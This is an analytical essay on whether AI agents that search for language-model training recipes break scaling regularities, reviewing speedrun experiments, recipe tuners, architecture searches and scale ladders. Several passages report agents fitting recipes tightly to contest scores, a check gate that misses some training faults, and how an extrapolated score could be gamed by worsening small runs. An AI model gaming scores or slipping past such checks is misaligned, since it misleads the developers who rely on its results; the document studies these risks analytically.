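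Their conclusion is plausible for small models on these benchmarks, but it could fail at larger scales. Large models can absorb more low-quality text, so careful filtering may help them less, and some of the newer model components were designed for larger models than these experiments tested. The choice of benchmarks also matters. A collection that included scientific papers, code and patents did worse than the 2019 web text, perhaps because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, so they think their error bars understate the uncertainty about the model recipes.

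Epoch AI also thinks data probably explains a large part of the efficiency gains. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, but their algorithms don't look very different. If efficiency improved 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's rough guess when later stages of training are included, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Changes in architecture seem unlikely to explain a gain that large, although scale-dependent gains could explain some of it.

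If data supplied most of the gains, the preserved exponents in the architecture experiments are weak evidence about most of recent progress. Changing the data also disturbed the relation between different losses more than any other change in the experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Patel and Han had to use benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the residual in loss isn't well defined for these gains. AI companies, unlike contestants in the speedrun, can change the data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, expects that automated researchers could make this kind of progress simply by training on different data and comparing the results.

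## What have automated searches found so far?

The largest gains from automated searches have come from running the same training calculation faster. Changes to the learning process have mostly produced smaller gains, and nearly all of these changes retune settings or combine previously published techniques. Faster execution should leave every known regularity intact, but a new update rule or schedule could disrupt hyperparameter transfer or stability.

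### Faster execution

*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuner that Amazon uses to speed up training on many GPUs. A coding agent changes how the training job divides the model among the GPUs, which intermediate results it keeps in memory and which kernels it runs. The score is tokens processed per second per GPU.

On three models from Amazon's advertising business, the tuned recipes were on average 1.7 times as fast as those of the team's experts. The best was 3.9 times as fast per GPU, but it ran on half as many GPUs, so the whole job ran only about twice as fast. On public recipes, the gain depended on how well people had already fitted the recipe to the hardware. MiniMax-M2's recipe, which its developers wrote for a different kind of training on twice as many GPUs, sped up by 164%. Llama-3.1-405B's recipe, which a vendor had tuned for the same hardware, sped up by 6.8%,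 and Mixtral-8x22B's didn't speed up at all. The searches on these three public recipes each took about 170 to 390 GPU-hours on average.

Such gains save hours without saving arithmetic, so the tuned recipe stays on the old frontier if we measure compute in operations.

But some settings that seem to affect only speed also change what the model learns. In a mixture-of-experts model, a capacity limit speeds up training by dropping tokens when too many go to the same expert. Another setting changes how GPUs exchange gradients (the directions in which to adjust the parameters), but it also makes the program add them up at lower precision. The job runs normally in both cases. Fan and colleagues therefore put a gate outside the agent's control. It refuses any change known to affect the data, the batch, the optimizer, the schedule, the loss, the routing of tokens to experts or the numerical precision.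 These are most of the things that a search like autoresearch is meant to change.

The gate also compares the candidate's loss on the first training step with the original recipe's, and rejects a difference of more than 5%. In tests, it passed all 460 legitimate runs. It caught all 29 forbidden settings and all five coding faults that changed the model's predictions, but missed nine other coding faults. Most of these affected only the parameter updates, for example by failing to combine gradients from different GPUs. The program computes the first step's loss before any update, so comparing that loss can't detect such faults. Fan and colleagues think this matters less for their agent, which edits only settings, not code. An agent that can rewrite the whole training loop could introduce these faults.

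Anthropic's reported 52× improvement on a training-code task also measures execution speed, comparing the code the agent received with the same code after its edits. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), Anthropic's evaluation has the agent optimize a model on a CPU node, without the GPUs that developers use for real training. Such a ratio depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Speedrun contestants achieved about 31× over their first script, while agents that started from a late record have gained only about 1%.

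A script that runs 52 times as fast helps a laboratory only to the extent that slow scripts were holding it back, and Anthropic's research hasn't sped up by anything like that factor. In September 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. METR cites two earlier figures from Anthropic, a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity and an eightfold rise in merged lines of code, but notes that the productivity estimate came with a strong warning and that lines of code are hard to translate into research progress.

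Much of the agents' credited work on the NanoGPT speedrun also concerns execution. METR lists four records by agents. Intology's Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation in one kernel, and Aster improved a kernel's use of memory. Hiverge's system changed how work was divided among GPUs and how the model gated skip connections, which carry signals past some layers. Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate and had the model start with short passages.

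Station also found that the compiled code for a standard script had been silently ignoring a setting for the attention window. People had missed the error for months, so they had been wrong about what their own recipe did. It's hard to know how much credit the agents deserve, though, because every record also credits a person and none of the teams disclosed how much compute the search used.

### Where the 38.7% came from

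Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, report one of the largest headline gains. They gave each agent a speciality, such as architecture, optimization or data, and a shared log of earlier trials. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.7 and could search the web. In 1,197 trials on three tasks they kept 45 changes:

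- On Parameter Golf, the contest for very small language models, they lowered bits per byte by 0.81%.
- On a 12-layer nanochat model, they raised the CORE score by 38.7%.
- On a small image-classification task, they shortened training by 4.59%.

These percentages aren't comparable. On the curve Gundlach and colleagues fitted, lowering total loss by 0.81% at Parameter Golf's budget would take about 1.2× as much compute. This estimate is rough because the contest scores a compressed model that also learns a little during evaluation. Still, the smallest of the three percentages may well represent more progress in learning than the largest.

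The nanochat search could use up to 2,400 H100-hours, and each trial could take up to 90 minutes on eight GPUs. The search improved the CORE score in four stages from a starting value of 0.1618.

| Change | CORE afterwards | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attention kernel | 0.1695 | 12% |
| More training tokens | 0.2029 | 53% |
| Still more training tokens | 0.2241 | 34% |
| Learned bias on the output | 0.2244 | 0.5% |

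In the original model, most layers could attend only to nearby tokens. This should reduce the arithmetic, but these layers used a slow kernel in the researchers' software. The systems agent let every layer attend to the full passage, so all 12 could use a fast kernel. Later agents used the saved time to train on more tokens.

The faster kernel probably wasn't the only source of those extra tokens. In the main account, the search raised the target ratio of training tokens to parameters from 12 to 100 and then to 130. For a model of nearly constant size, that means about eleven times the training compute. A better attention kernel is unlikely to make training eleven times as fast, so the starting run probably finished long before the 90-minute limit. (An appendix associates the three ratios with successive stages of training, so the exact increase is uncertain.)

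If so, most of the 38.7% came from moving along the compute frontier to a larger budget. A 12-layer model with 130 tokens per parameter is also far from the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, and a larger model would probably have scored higher with the same number of operations. Karpathy had lowered this ratio to reach a fixed score in the least time.

The nanochat result is a large exception only in that its score rose a lot under a time limit. The search kept the original split between Muon and AdamW, and the change to full attention made the architecture more conventional. The result gives no reason to expect other regularities to fail. The output bias might improve learning slightly, but a gain of 0.0003 is too small to distinguish from noise.

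### Retuned settings and used-up margins

In July 2026, METR reported a test of six agents on a speedrun script that people had already optimized heavily. The agents started from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and GPU time. METR then re-ran the scripts with claimed improvements at least 40 times. Claude Opus 4.8's final script was about 1.5% faster than the original, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

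METR summarizes each run by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human contributors would achieve the same speed-up. Calculating the horizon for different human costs also shows where the agent's progress slowed. If people need $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, GPT-5.5's horizon is $2,300, so it had gained 0.92% by then (2,300/2,500). If people need $10,000 for each 1%, its horizon is $9,400, so it had gained 0.94%. The agent therefore gained almost nothing from the roughly $7,000 it spent in between. At METR's central estimate of $2,500 for each 1%, $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since METR gave them continuous access to 32 GPUs and thinks they used this compute inefficiently.

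The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas acceptable, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Opus 4.8 got its best result by shortening the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and giving more of them to the final stage, which trains on long passages. It also narrowed the attention window in that stage. GPT-5.5 rewrote the data loader, the change the maintainer liked most, and averaged the output layer's weights over recent steps. Of these changes, only the data loader rewrite is purely about execution.

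The maintainer rejected some changes because they depended too closely on the target loss. One change from GPT-5.5 stopped updating the largest weight matrices in some layers once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saves a little time at the end of a run in this contest, but a developer who wanted to train longer, or to a different loss, would have to remove it.

Ning and colleagues' agents also finished close to their limits. The image-classification recipe had to average at least 96% accuracy, and the accepted one averaged 96.008%, a margin of less than one image in the 10,000-image test set. In Parameter Golf, the code and compressed model had to total less than 16,000,000 bytes, and one of the later accepted entries totaled 15,995,930.

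This is what we should expect when a score doesn't reward spare capacity. It supports the earlier argument about stability margins, but only indirectly, because none of these examples measures how close training came to failing. If searches use up stability in the same way, a recipe could work reliably in the contest and still leave little room for a higher learning rate or a larger model. Hyperparameter changes are therefore less harmless than they look, because familiar changes may combine into a recipe that works only in a narrow range.

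### New combinations of published techniques

Prime Intellect's August study tested how much agents could achieve without looking up recent human solutions. It ran 18 models a total of 153 times on the speedrun track that counts optimizer steps, with eight H200 GPUs per run and no internet access. The agents knew a better method existed but didn't have its code.

To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed random seeds and reach a mean loss below 3.27859, slightly under the official target of 3.28. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.0013, that margin is about three standard errors, so a recipe whose true mean was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand tries. The winner's curse can still affect the results because agents try many recipes, but the requirement rejects most of the recipes that autoresearch would accept on the basis of a single lucky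 run.

| Model | Best result, steps | Share of gap to human record closed | Time, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps. Fable 5 cut that by 17%, while the best human claim, 2,600 steps, is a 21% cut. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model ended about 54 steps apart after a day. The times vary because the researchers continued only the most promising runs.

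Most models found similar techniques. They rescaled updates according to their direction, set upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged the weights near the end. Prime Intellect found that all the successful techniques closely resembled ones in the literature.

The stronger models ran better experiments. Weaker models often rejected an idea after testing it with one seed, or after a crash they had caused. Stronger models returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new way of normalizing updates had made them useless.

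When Fable 5 ran out of individual improvements, it tested pairs of changes that made the recipe worse separately but better together. This overcomes a weakness of greedy search, which rejects any change that doesn't help on its own. It also makes the result harder to explain, because you can't learn either change's value by testing it alone. All the parts of such a recipe are familiar, but knowing how each behaves elsewhere isn't enough to predict how the whole recipe will perform.

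The agents' experiments with Muon raise another difficulty. Muon adjusts each matrix of updates so that its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions, are all fairly close to 1. It does this by repeatedly applying a polynomial to each singular value x:

p(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵

Kimi K3's starting coefficients left the values between about 0.68 and 1.13 after six repetitions. It found coefficients that put them between 0.984 and 0.996, much closer to the ideal, but the training loss was 0.0021 higher. GPT-5.6 Sol also tried making the values more equal, and its loss was 0.0028 higher. Differences this small between single runs could be chance, but neither result supports the idea that making the values more equal improves Muon. People invented Muon and use it in large models, so automated searches aren't the only source of methods that aren't fully understood.

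Changes to the update rule could disturb hyperparameter transfer, because rules for scaling the learning rate depend on assumptions about the size of each update. One of the best recipes in Prime Intellect's earlier search, from May 2026, keeps the ratio of update size to weight size at or above 0.3825. The agent chose that number for a 124-million-parameter model, and it might be wrong for a larger one. But limits on updates can also make training more stable, so it is unclear whether they help or hurt transfer.

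The May search had much more compute and more outside help. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used 14,000 H200-hours on about 10,000 runs and could read the contest's public submissions. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990 at the time. But its recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant that a human contestant published during the contest. Opus 4.7 found this variant only after the researchers restarted it, which was one of their roughly 100 interventions.

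GPT-5.5 took part in both studies. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, but only to 3,234 in August, when it had no internet access. It also had much less time in August, and in May it could build on Opus 4.7's work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human ideas. It does suggest that the May record overstates what GPT-5.5 could discover by itself.

One combination that Ning and colleagues' agents found could affect the link between loss and ability. During evaluation, the agents' final Parameter Golf recipe scores the model on each passage and then updates the model on that passage. Adding an extra loss term to only these updates improved the score. The contest's rules allow this, but the score then reflects both the trained model and its ability to adapt to the test text. A developer who deployed the model without such updates couldn't assume that its benchmark results would improve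 as much as the score did.

Other searches show how much the starting point and luck matter. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave several agents 50 experiments each to train a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one GPU. The best recipe by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.758 bits per byte, compared with 0.970 for GPT-5.2. Both used conventional Transformers with different sizes and known refinements, and GPT-5.2 lost many experiments to programming errors. When the researchers repeated GPT-5.2's search five times with identical inputs, the results ranged from 0.964 to 1.020. A loop modelled on Karpathy's scored 1.020, the same as the worst of these runs, so a single comparison between two search systems can easily mislead.

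The start-up Recursive has reported some of the strongest results. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) describes its system, which runs many lines of research in parallel and uses each experiment's results to choose the next. According to BestHub, the system lowered the best result on a version of Karpathy's five-minute task from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. On the Gundlach fit, this 2.8% reduction would match the gain from very roughly 1.8× as much compute, although some of it may come from faster code. Starting from a plain Transformer with AdamW, the system reduced the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the previous best, set by a community of people and agents.

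Amazon, which supplies Recursive's computing, says in a press release that the system "beat a two-year human leaderboard record" on the NanoGPT speedrun. The contest was about two years old, and the system beat the previous record by about 3%, which is more than the average recent improvement but still ordinary for this contest. The reduction from the plain Transformer is more impressive, but it mostly shows how quickly a system can catch up when it starts far behind what people already know.

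### The search for new methods

Prime Intellect also tested whether agents could invent something new. In one stage of the May search, every idea had to pass a novelty check before the agents could try it. The agents produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. In August, removing internet access made the models slightly more creative, but none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

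In Ning and colleagues' study, about 13% of trials came from agents working on architecture, including changes to attention and to the connections between layers. The researchers similarly concluded that the agents combined, transferred and repaired known techniques, and never proposed anything as novel as the original Transformer.

A breakthrough is a very demanding standard. Of the 77 speedrun records that METR classified, 73 credit no agent, and only one of those, Muon, was a breakthrough. If each of the 45 changes that Ning and colleagues' agents kept had a one-in-73 chance of being a breakthrough, there would be a 54% chance of finding none. None of the four records credited to agents was an invention, compared with a third of all the later records. But at that rate, four records would contain no inventions about 20% of the time. Neither result can show that agents are less inventive.

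The failed novelty test is stronger evidence because it gave the agents many opportunities. Intology's NanoGPT-Bench is also stronger evidence. Its agents work for about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access, and Prime Intellect reports that they recover less than 10% of what people achieved in five months. This could mean that agents lack good ideas, or that 2.7 days is too short to match months of work by many contributors.

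New methods are the kind of finding most likely to disturb several regularities at once, because researchers haven't measured how they behave outside the search. The Transformer changed the scaling exponent itself. So far, automated searches have produced almost no new methods to test.

### How far the evidence supports the sceptics

The record fits the sceptical reply well. Most finds are modest, and the biggest ones usually involve faster execution, a poorly fitted starting recipe or more compute. Even Fable 5's much larger gain used ingredients related to published work. In these searches, no agent discovered a highly efficient recipe that also breaks an important regularity.

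But most of these searches would have struggled to find one. Gains that appear only at larger scale don't show up with the speedrun's small model and target loss, as was also true in the human contest. Short trials also favour changes that help immediately, so an agent that needs to improve a score overnight has good reason to adjust the schedule before trying to replace the Transformer.

Agents also remember much of the literature. In an earlier METR experiment, which started from record 12, Opus 4.7 proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from record 14. METR didn't use those runs as evidence for its main results. When a model remembers an effective technique, trying it is usually better than inventing one. Agents may rely less on known techniques once they run out of them, although METR's GPT-5.5 run suggests that they could stop making progress instead.

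Larger budgets help some models more than others. Fable 5 reduced the step count by 280 in its first day and by another 284 over the following week or so, so it was still improving long after a typical overnight search would stop. Most of the other searches used older models, including Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, so their results probably understate what agents can do now.

Published work may also be unrepresentative. Fan and colleagues note that companies rarely publish their tuned recipes, and a laboratory has little reason to reveal an unusual method that gives it an advantage. Public searches usually take place in contests with strict rules and maintainers who reject brittle changes. Unfamiliar recipes are therefore less likely to be published, even if companies have found them.

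Data is the largest untested area, because most of these searches couldn't change the training text. In Ning and colleagues' nanochat search, one of the five agents specialized in data, but it could use only text the researchers had prepared. That agent produced none of the five improvements the search kept.

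## Do the gains hold at larger scale, and does that test favour predictable recipes?

Most searches for better training recipes have used models with at most a few hundred million parameters. A developer who wants to train a model a thousand times larger can't try every candidate at full size. Developers therefore use a scale ladder, a series of increasingly large test runs that a recipe must pass before they use it to train a full-size model. People who doubt that search collects exceptions can make a stronger case from the ladder than from the history of small gains, because a recipe that behaves unpredictably as models grow seems likely to fail one of these tests.

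### How a scale ladder works

The developer trains many small models with each candidate recipe, fits a curve to their losses and extends it to the target budget. The developer then trains larger models with the recipes that have the best predicted results, to check the predictions. If a recipe still looks good in these larger runs, the developer uses it for the full-size model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a ladder of test models that Meta trained with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. Meta assumed that the best number of training tokens follows a power law in compute. It extended that law to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times the largest test budget, and estimated that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

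Meta also predicted benchmark scores. It estimated the probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted that into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The forecast only slightly underestimated the finished model's scores. Meta fitted the curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which used different data and a different tokenizer, so the relation between probability and accuracy seems to have held despite a change of data that can disturb other relations between losses.

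*ArchSpace* (2026) provides ladders for the designs of two newer open models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. Both designs use full attention in only one layer out of four. In the other layers, Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, a substitute that needs less compute, and OLMo3 attends only to nearby tokens. At each of five compute budgets, the researchers trained several model sizes and tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each. They fitted a scaling law to the results and tested its predictions with runs at larger budgets.

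*DataDecide* (2025) distinguishes two ways to choose between recipes using small runs. One is to train every recipe at a single small size and assume that the winner there will also win at the target size. The other is to train each recipe at several sizes, fit a curve to each recipe's results, and choose the recipe whose curve predicts the best result at the target size.

Small runs can take very little compute. DataDecide covers 25 training collections and 14 small scales. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports as DataDecide's main result that scores based on the probability of the right answers predicted the ranking of billion-parameter models, using 0.01% of the compute those models needed.

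Other ladders use more compute. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits laws that predict loss from model size, training length and the share of text from each source. Laws fitted to small runs also worked well for larger models. But the small runs together took about as much compute as the large runs used to test the laws, although the large runs could have used more compute by training on far more text.

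### Why the ladder might protect a regularity

Suppose a search has enough compute for a thousand small runs but only one full-size run. It has to rely on some relation between small and large results, or the small runs would be useless. If a recipe does worse at larger scale than that relation predicts, larger test runs will probably reveal this, and the developer will drop it. The remaining recipes follow at least one regularity well enough to be useful. Selection for large residuals may favour recipes that depart from what researchers know, but the need to extrapolate counteracts this.

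Familiar designs have a further advantage because developers already have fitted scaling laws and tuned settings for them. An unfamiliar design needs its own series of training runs at increasing scale, and the developer may decide that a 1% gain isn't worth the effort.

Developers also choose measures that behave predictably. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares ways of selecting training data across 53 combinations of model size and training length, with models from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. Its scaling analyses use the version of the MMLU exam with the "cleaner scaling properties". This is a sensible choice, but some of the predictability comes from the measure and would not appear if the developer scored the same models differently.

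A developer testing recipes on the ladder drops one that does worse than predicted but keeps one that does better. Meta, for example, had no reason to discard Llama 3 for beating its forecast. So the test favours recipes that do at least as well as predicted, which isn't quite the same as favouring predictable ones.

How much this matters depends on how many large runs the developer can do. Suppose 20 recipes each save 2% of compute in small runs. Each recipe's expected saving at large scale is also 2%, but the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for ten of them and 4 points for the other ten.

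A developer with a single large run is better off choosing a predictable recipe, because an unpredictable one offers the same average saving but has a 31% chance of being worse than the standard recipe. But a developer who can test all 20 at large scale and keep the best should expect a saving of about 2.8% from the best predictable recipe and about 8.2% from the best unpredictable one. The winner would be an unpredictable recipe more than 99% of the time. The reply therefore works well when large runs are scarce, but selection can favour unpredictable recipes when they are plentiful.

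### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

Gains found in small models sometimes fade in larger ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of about 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Training length ranged from the amount of text that Hoffmann's rule recommends (about 20 tokens per parameter) to eight times that amount. The paper measured an optimizer's speed by the number of tokens it needed to reach a given loss.

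Earlier papers often claimed that a new optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed for a model with 100 million parameters. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

The best optimizers, including Muon and Soap, adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of treating every number separately. AdamW needed 1.3 to 1.4 times as many tokens as they did for the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion parameters. A developer who relied on the 1.4 figure at that size would expect to need 71% of AdamW's tokens, but would need about 91%. These optimizers also do more arithmetic per step. With good code this adds less than 10% to the time, but that could still cancel most of the token saving at 1.2 billion parameters.

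Tests that stopped at about half a billion parameters might have missed the decline, because the advantage was still around 1.3 times up to that size. The decline is less certain than the measurements at small sizes, because the researchers tuned the optimizers directly on models of up to 520 million parameters, then extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. If that extrapolation suited AdamW better than its rivals, the rivals' advantage would look smaller than it is.

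The best optimizer also changed with the amount of data. Muon did best at the shorter training lengths, while Soap and another matrix method, Kron, did better with eight times the recommended amount of data. Comparing losses partway through training was also unreliable, because the curves could cross as the learning rate fell towards the end. A search that stops candidates early to save compute could easily keep the wrong one.

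Other comparisons give mixed evidence on how general the decline is. Held and colleagues also saw Muon's lead over AdamW shrink, but Ferbach and colleagues fitted nearly equal exponents, which imply a steady advantage. Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon in a different benchmark. Wen and colleagues attribute that result largely to smaller batches, which favour methods that average out noise.

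Developers of large models have nevertheless adopted Muon, and both ladders in *ArchSpace* combine it with AdamW. Apparently its smaller gain at scale was still enough to justify using it, or it had other benefits. A recipe can therefore pass a ladder even if its gain shrinks at larger scale.

### AIRA-Compose and the claim of 54% faster scaling

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether agents' designs still perform well at a much larger scale. In its AIRA-Compose system, 11 AI agents had 24 hours to arrange basic building blocks into language-model architectures. The agents tested candidates with millions of parameters, and the researchers then scaled the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

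The search produced 14 architectures in two families. AIRAformers use Transformer components, and AIRAhybrids combine those components with Mamba layers. At 1 billion parameters, these designs consistently outperformed both Llama 3.2, Meta's standard Transformer, and designs from an earlier search system called Composer. One AIRAformer improved accuracy on downstream tests by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, and one AIRAhybrid by 3.8%.

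These results support the reply, because the designs won in tiny models and kept an advantage in much larger ones. But according to Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, the comparison at 1 billion parameters used a fixed number of tokens. A design that does more arithmetic per token would then use more compute, so better accuracy doesn't by itself show that it is more efficient.

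Pepe and colleagues also claim that a design called AIRAformer-C "scales" 54% faster than Llama 3.2. The figure describes how quickly loss falls along the compute frontier as compute grows, not how long the model takes to train. The most natural reading is that the fitted line is 1.54 times as steep.

If that slope is the scaling exponent for reducible loss, the claim is enormous. The compute-equivalent gain would grow as

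f(C) = (C/C₀)^(1 − 1/1.54) ≈ (C/C₀)^0.35

where C₀ is the budget at which the two designs are equally good. Every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 2.2, and a thousandfold increase would multiply it by about 11. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the modern Transformer's exponent was only 39% larger than the LSTM's. It would be remarkable if rearranging familiar components for a day produced a bigger change than that.

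A fitted slope can change this much without any change to the models. The exponent that Ferbach and colleagues fitted to one set of AdamW runs happened to rise by the same 54% when they changed their assumptions about the floor. So the comparison with Llama 3.2 means little unless both fits use the same assumptions about the floor.

The claim also rests on only three model sizes. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) shows the usual way to make such a fit. It trains four sizes, from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, at five budgets between 2 × 10^19 and 4 × 10^20 operations. At each budget, it fits a parabola to the losses and takes the model size at the lowest point as the best. The frontier is a line through these five points.

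With only three sizes at each budget, a parabola fits all the measurements exactly, so the fit doesn't show how noisy they are. If AIRA-Compose used this method and a similar range, applying its slope at Llama 3's budget would mean extending the line by a factor of about 95,000.

Selection adds a further bias. The accuracy figures are for the designs labelled D and the scaling figures are for those labelled C, which suggests that each headline number comes from the design that did best on that measure. Even if all 14 designs had the same true slope, the steepest measured slope would exceed it by about 1.7 standard errors on average.

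By this measure of scaling, Composer, an earlier automated search, selected architectures that improved less with compute than human designs did. AIRAformer-C scaled 71% faster than Composer's best Transformer but only 54% faster than Llama 3.2, a human design, so Composer's Transformer scaled about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2. Similarly, AIRAhybrid-C scaled 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid but only 23% faster than Nemotron-2, another human design (in a modified form, according to Scripps AI Enablement).

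Nobody seems to have replicated the 54% figure. The catalogue lists the code as unreleased, which makes replication harder. The accuracy gains are modest and plausible, and they are better evidence about AIRA-Compose than the slope is.

In a companion system, AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On two tests with long inputs, their mechanisms came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. On Karpathy's five-minute task, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, compared with 0.9697 in the overnight session described earlier. That difference is not much larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds.

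### What the ladder leaves untested

A scaling ladder mostly preserves the relation between loss at small scale and loss at large scale. Benchmark scores are harder to use, because many don't change smoothly as models grow. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. A developer who rejected every recipe with an irregular benchmark would have few left, so in practice developers rely mostly on loss.

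A ladder tests hyperparameter transfer if the developer sets the learning rate of each larger model by a rule, because a recipe for which the rule doesn't work will do badly and probably fail the test. *ArchSpace* instead searches for the best learning rate and batch size again at every budget. That gives a more accurate curve, but it would also let a recipe pass even if the usual transfer rule no longer worked for it.

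Larger runs give some information about stability, since a recipe that often diverges will probably do so before it reaches the largest scale. They don't test the other properties that a search's score leaves out, such as how the model responds to later training. If deviations in these properties are unrelated to how well loss extrapolates, selecting recipes through larger runs won't reduce them.

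Ladders can also discard valuable recipes. A recipe whose advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, might look worse than its rival in the smallest runs, and a developer who ranks candidates at one small size would then reject it. Fitting curves to runs at several sizes could prevent this if the recipe's steeper slope is already visible, but not if the benefit appears only beyond the largest test run. A ladder that always used about 20 tokens per parameter could miss Soap and Kron in a similar way.

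This limit makes the ladder conservative, which supports the reply as long as large runs remain scarce. Developers can't do as many large runs as they would like, but large companies can already search well above the scale of the public contests. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. One per cent of the compute used to train Llama 3 would be enough for about 3,200 such runs, more than twice the number of trials in the search by Ning and colleagues. Developers would still need to extrapolate from 1 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, but a search at the 1-billion-parameter scale could find recipes that don't work in tiny models.

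### Searching on an extrapolated score

A developer might try to find recipes whose advantage grows with scale by scoring each recipe on its predicted loss at full size. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. The accuracy of the law they fitted to small models also depended on how those models were trained. Tuning separately for each combination of size and data halved the squared error of the law's predictions, and letting the learning rate decay cut it by 98%.

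An automated search would tend to select recipes for which such errors are favourable. Suppose it tests each recipe at five budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, and uses a straight line to predict the result at 10^22. Let y₁ to y₅ be the logarithms of the reducible loss, from the smallest budget to the largest. An ordinary least-squares fit gives

predicted y = −1.4y₁ − 0.6y₂ + 0.2y₃ + 1.0y₄ + 1.8y₅

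If every measurement has independent noise of 0.1%, the prediction has noise of about 0.26%. Because loss falls slowly with compute, a small error in loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute. With the exponent of 0.093 from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the best of 1,000 recipes with no real effect would appear to save about 9% of compute at the target. Ranking the same recipes at a single budget would produce a false gain of about 3.5%.

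More seriously, the minus signs let an agent improve its score by making the smallest models worse. If an edit raises their reducible loss by 1% and changes nothing else, the line becomes steeper and the predicted loss at the target falls by 1.4%. The recipe then appears to give the same gain as about 16% more compute, although it hasn't improved at any size.

The agent could do this without intending to. Small models are more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, so a poorly tuned recipe can lose more performance at small scale than at large scale and look as if it scales well. The same effect could distort slopes like the one reported for AIRAformer-C if the researchers tuned the designs unequally.

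Tuning each size separately removes some of the false steepness, and a larger run can reveal the rest. Lourie and colleagues validated their laws on models of up to 134 million parameters and kept models of 268 million for the final test. A recipe search could test its finalists the same way, as long as the agent never sees the results of the final runs. If it does, those runs become part of the score, and the developer needs a still larger run to check the finalists.

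## How could anyone tell that a discovered recipe has broken a regularity that matters?

A final run hidden from the agent can confirm that a recipe's loss holds up at larger scale, but it can't reveal changes in properties that nobody measures. The regularities most worth measuring are the ones people already use to make decisions.

| Regularity | Who relies on it, and for what | What a break would look like | Does an efficiency test reveal it? |
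|---|---|---|---|
| Loss predicts benchmark scores | Developers, to forecast what a planned model can do | A model scores well above or below others with the same loss | Only if the test includes benchmarks |
| Hyperparameters carry over to larger models | Developers, who can't tune at full size | The rule gives a learning rate far from the best one | Only if the larger runs use the rule without retuning |
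| Lower loss gives a better model after later training | Teams that fine-tune a model others have trained | The model with the lower loss ends up worse | No |
| More training compute means more capability | Regulators, to decide which models need extra checks | A highly capable model stays below the legal threshold | Yes, but the developer may not publish the result |
| Interpretability methods work, and a model's written reasoning is readable | Safety researchers and auditors, to find out why a model behaves as it does | The methods recover little, or people can't follow the reasoning | No |

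### Same loss, different model

Many settings of a network's parameters can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls this underspecification and argues that the differences come from the algorithms the networks have learned. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends reporting both validation loss and benchmark scores, because two optimizers may reach similar loss but produce models with different abilities.

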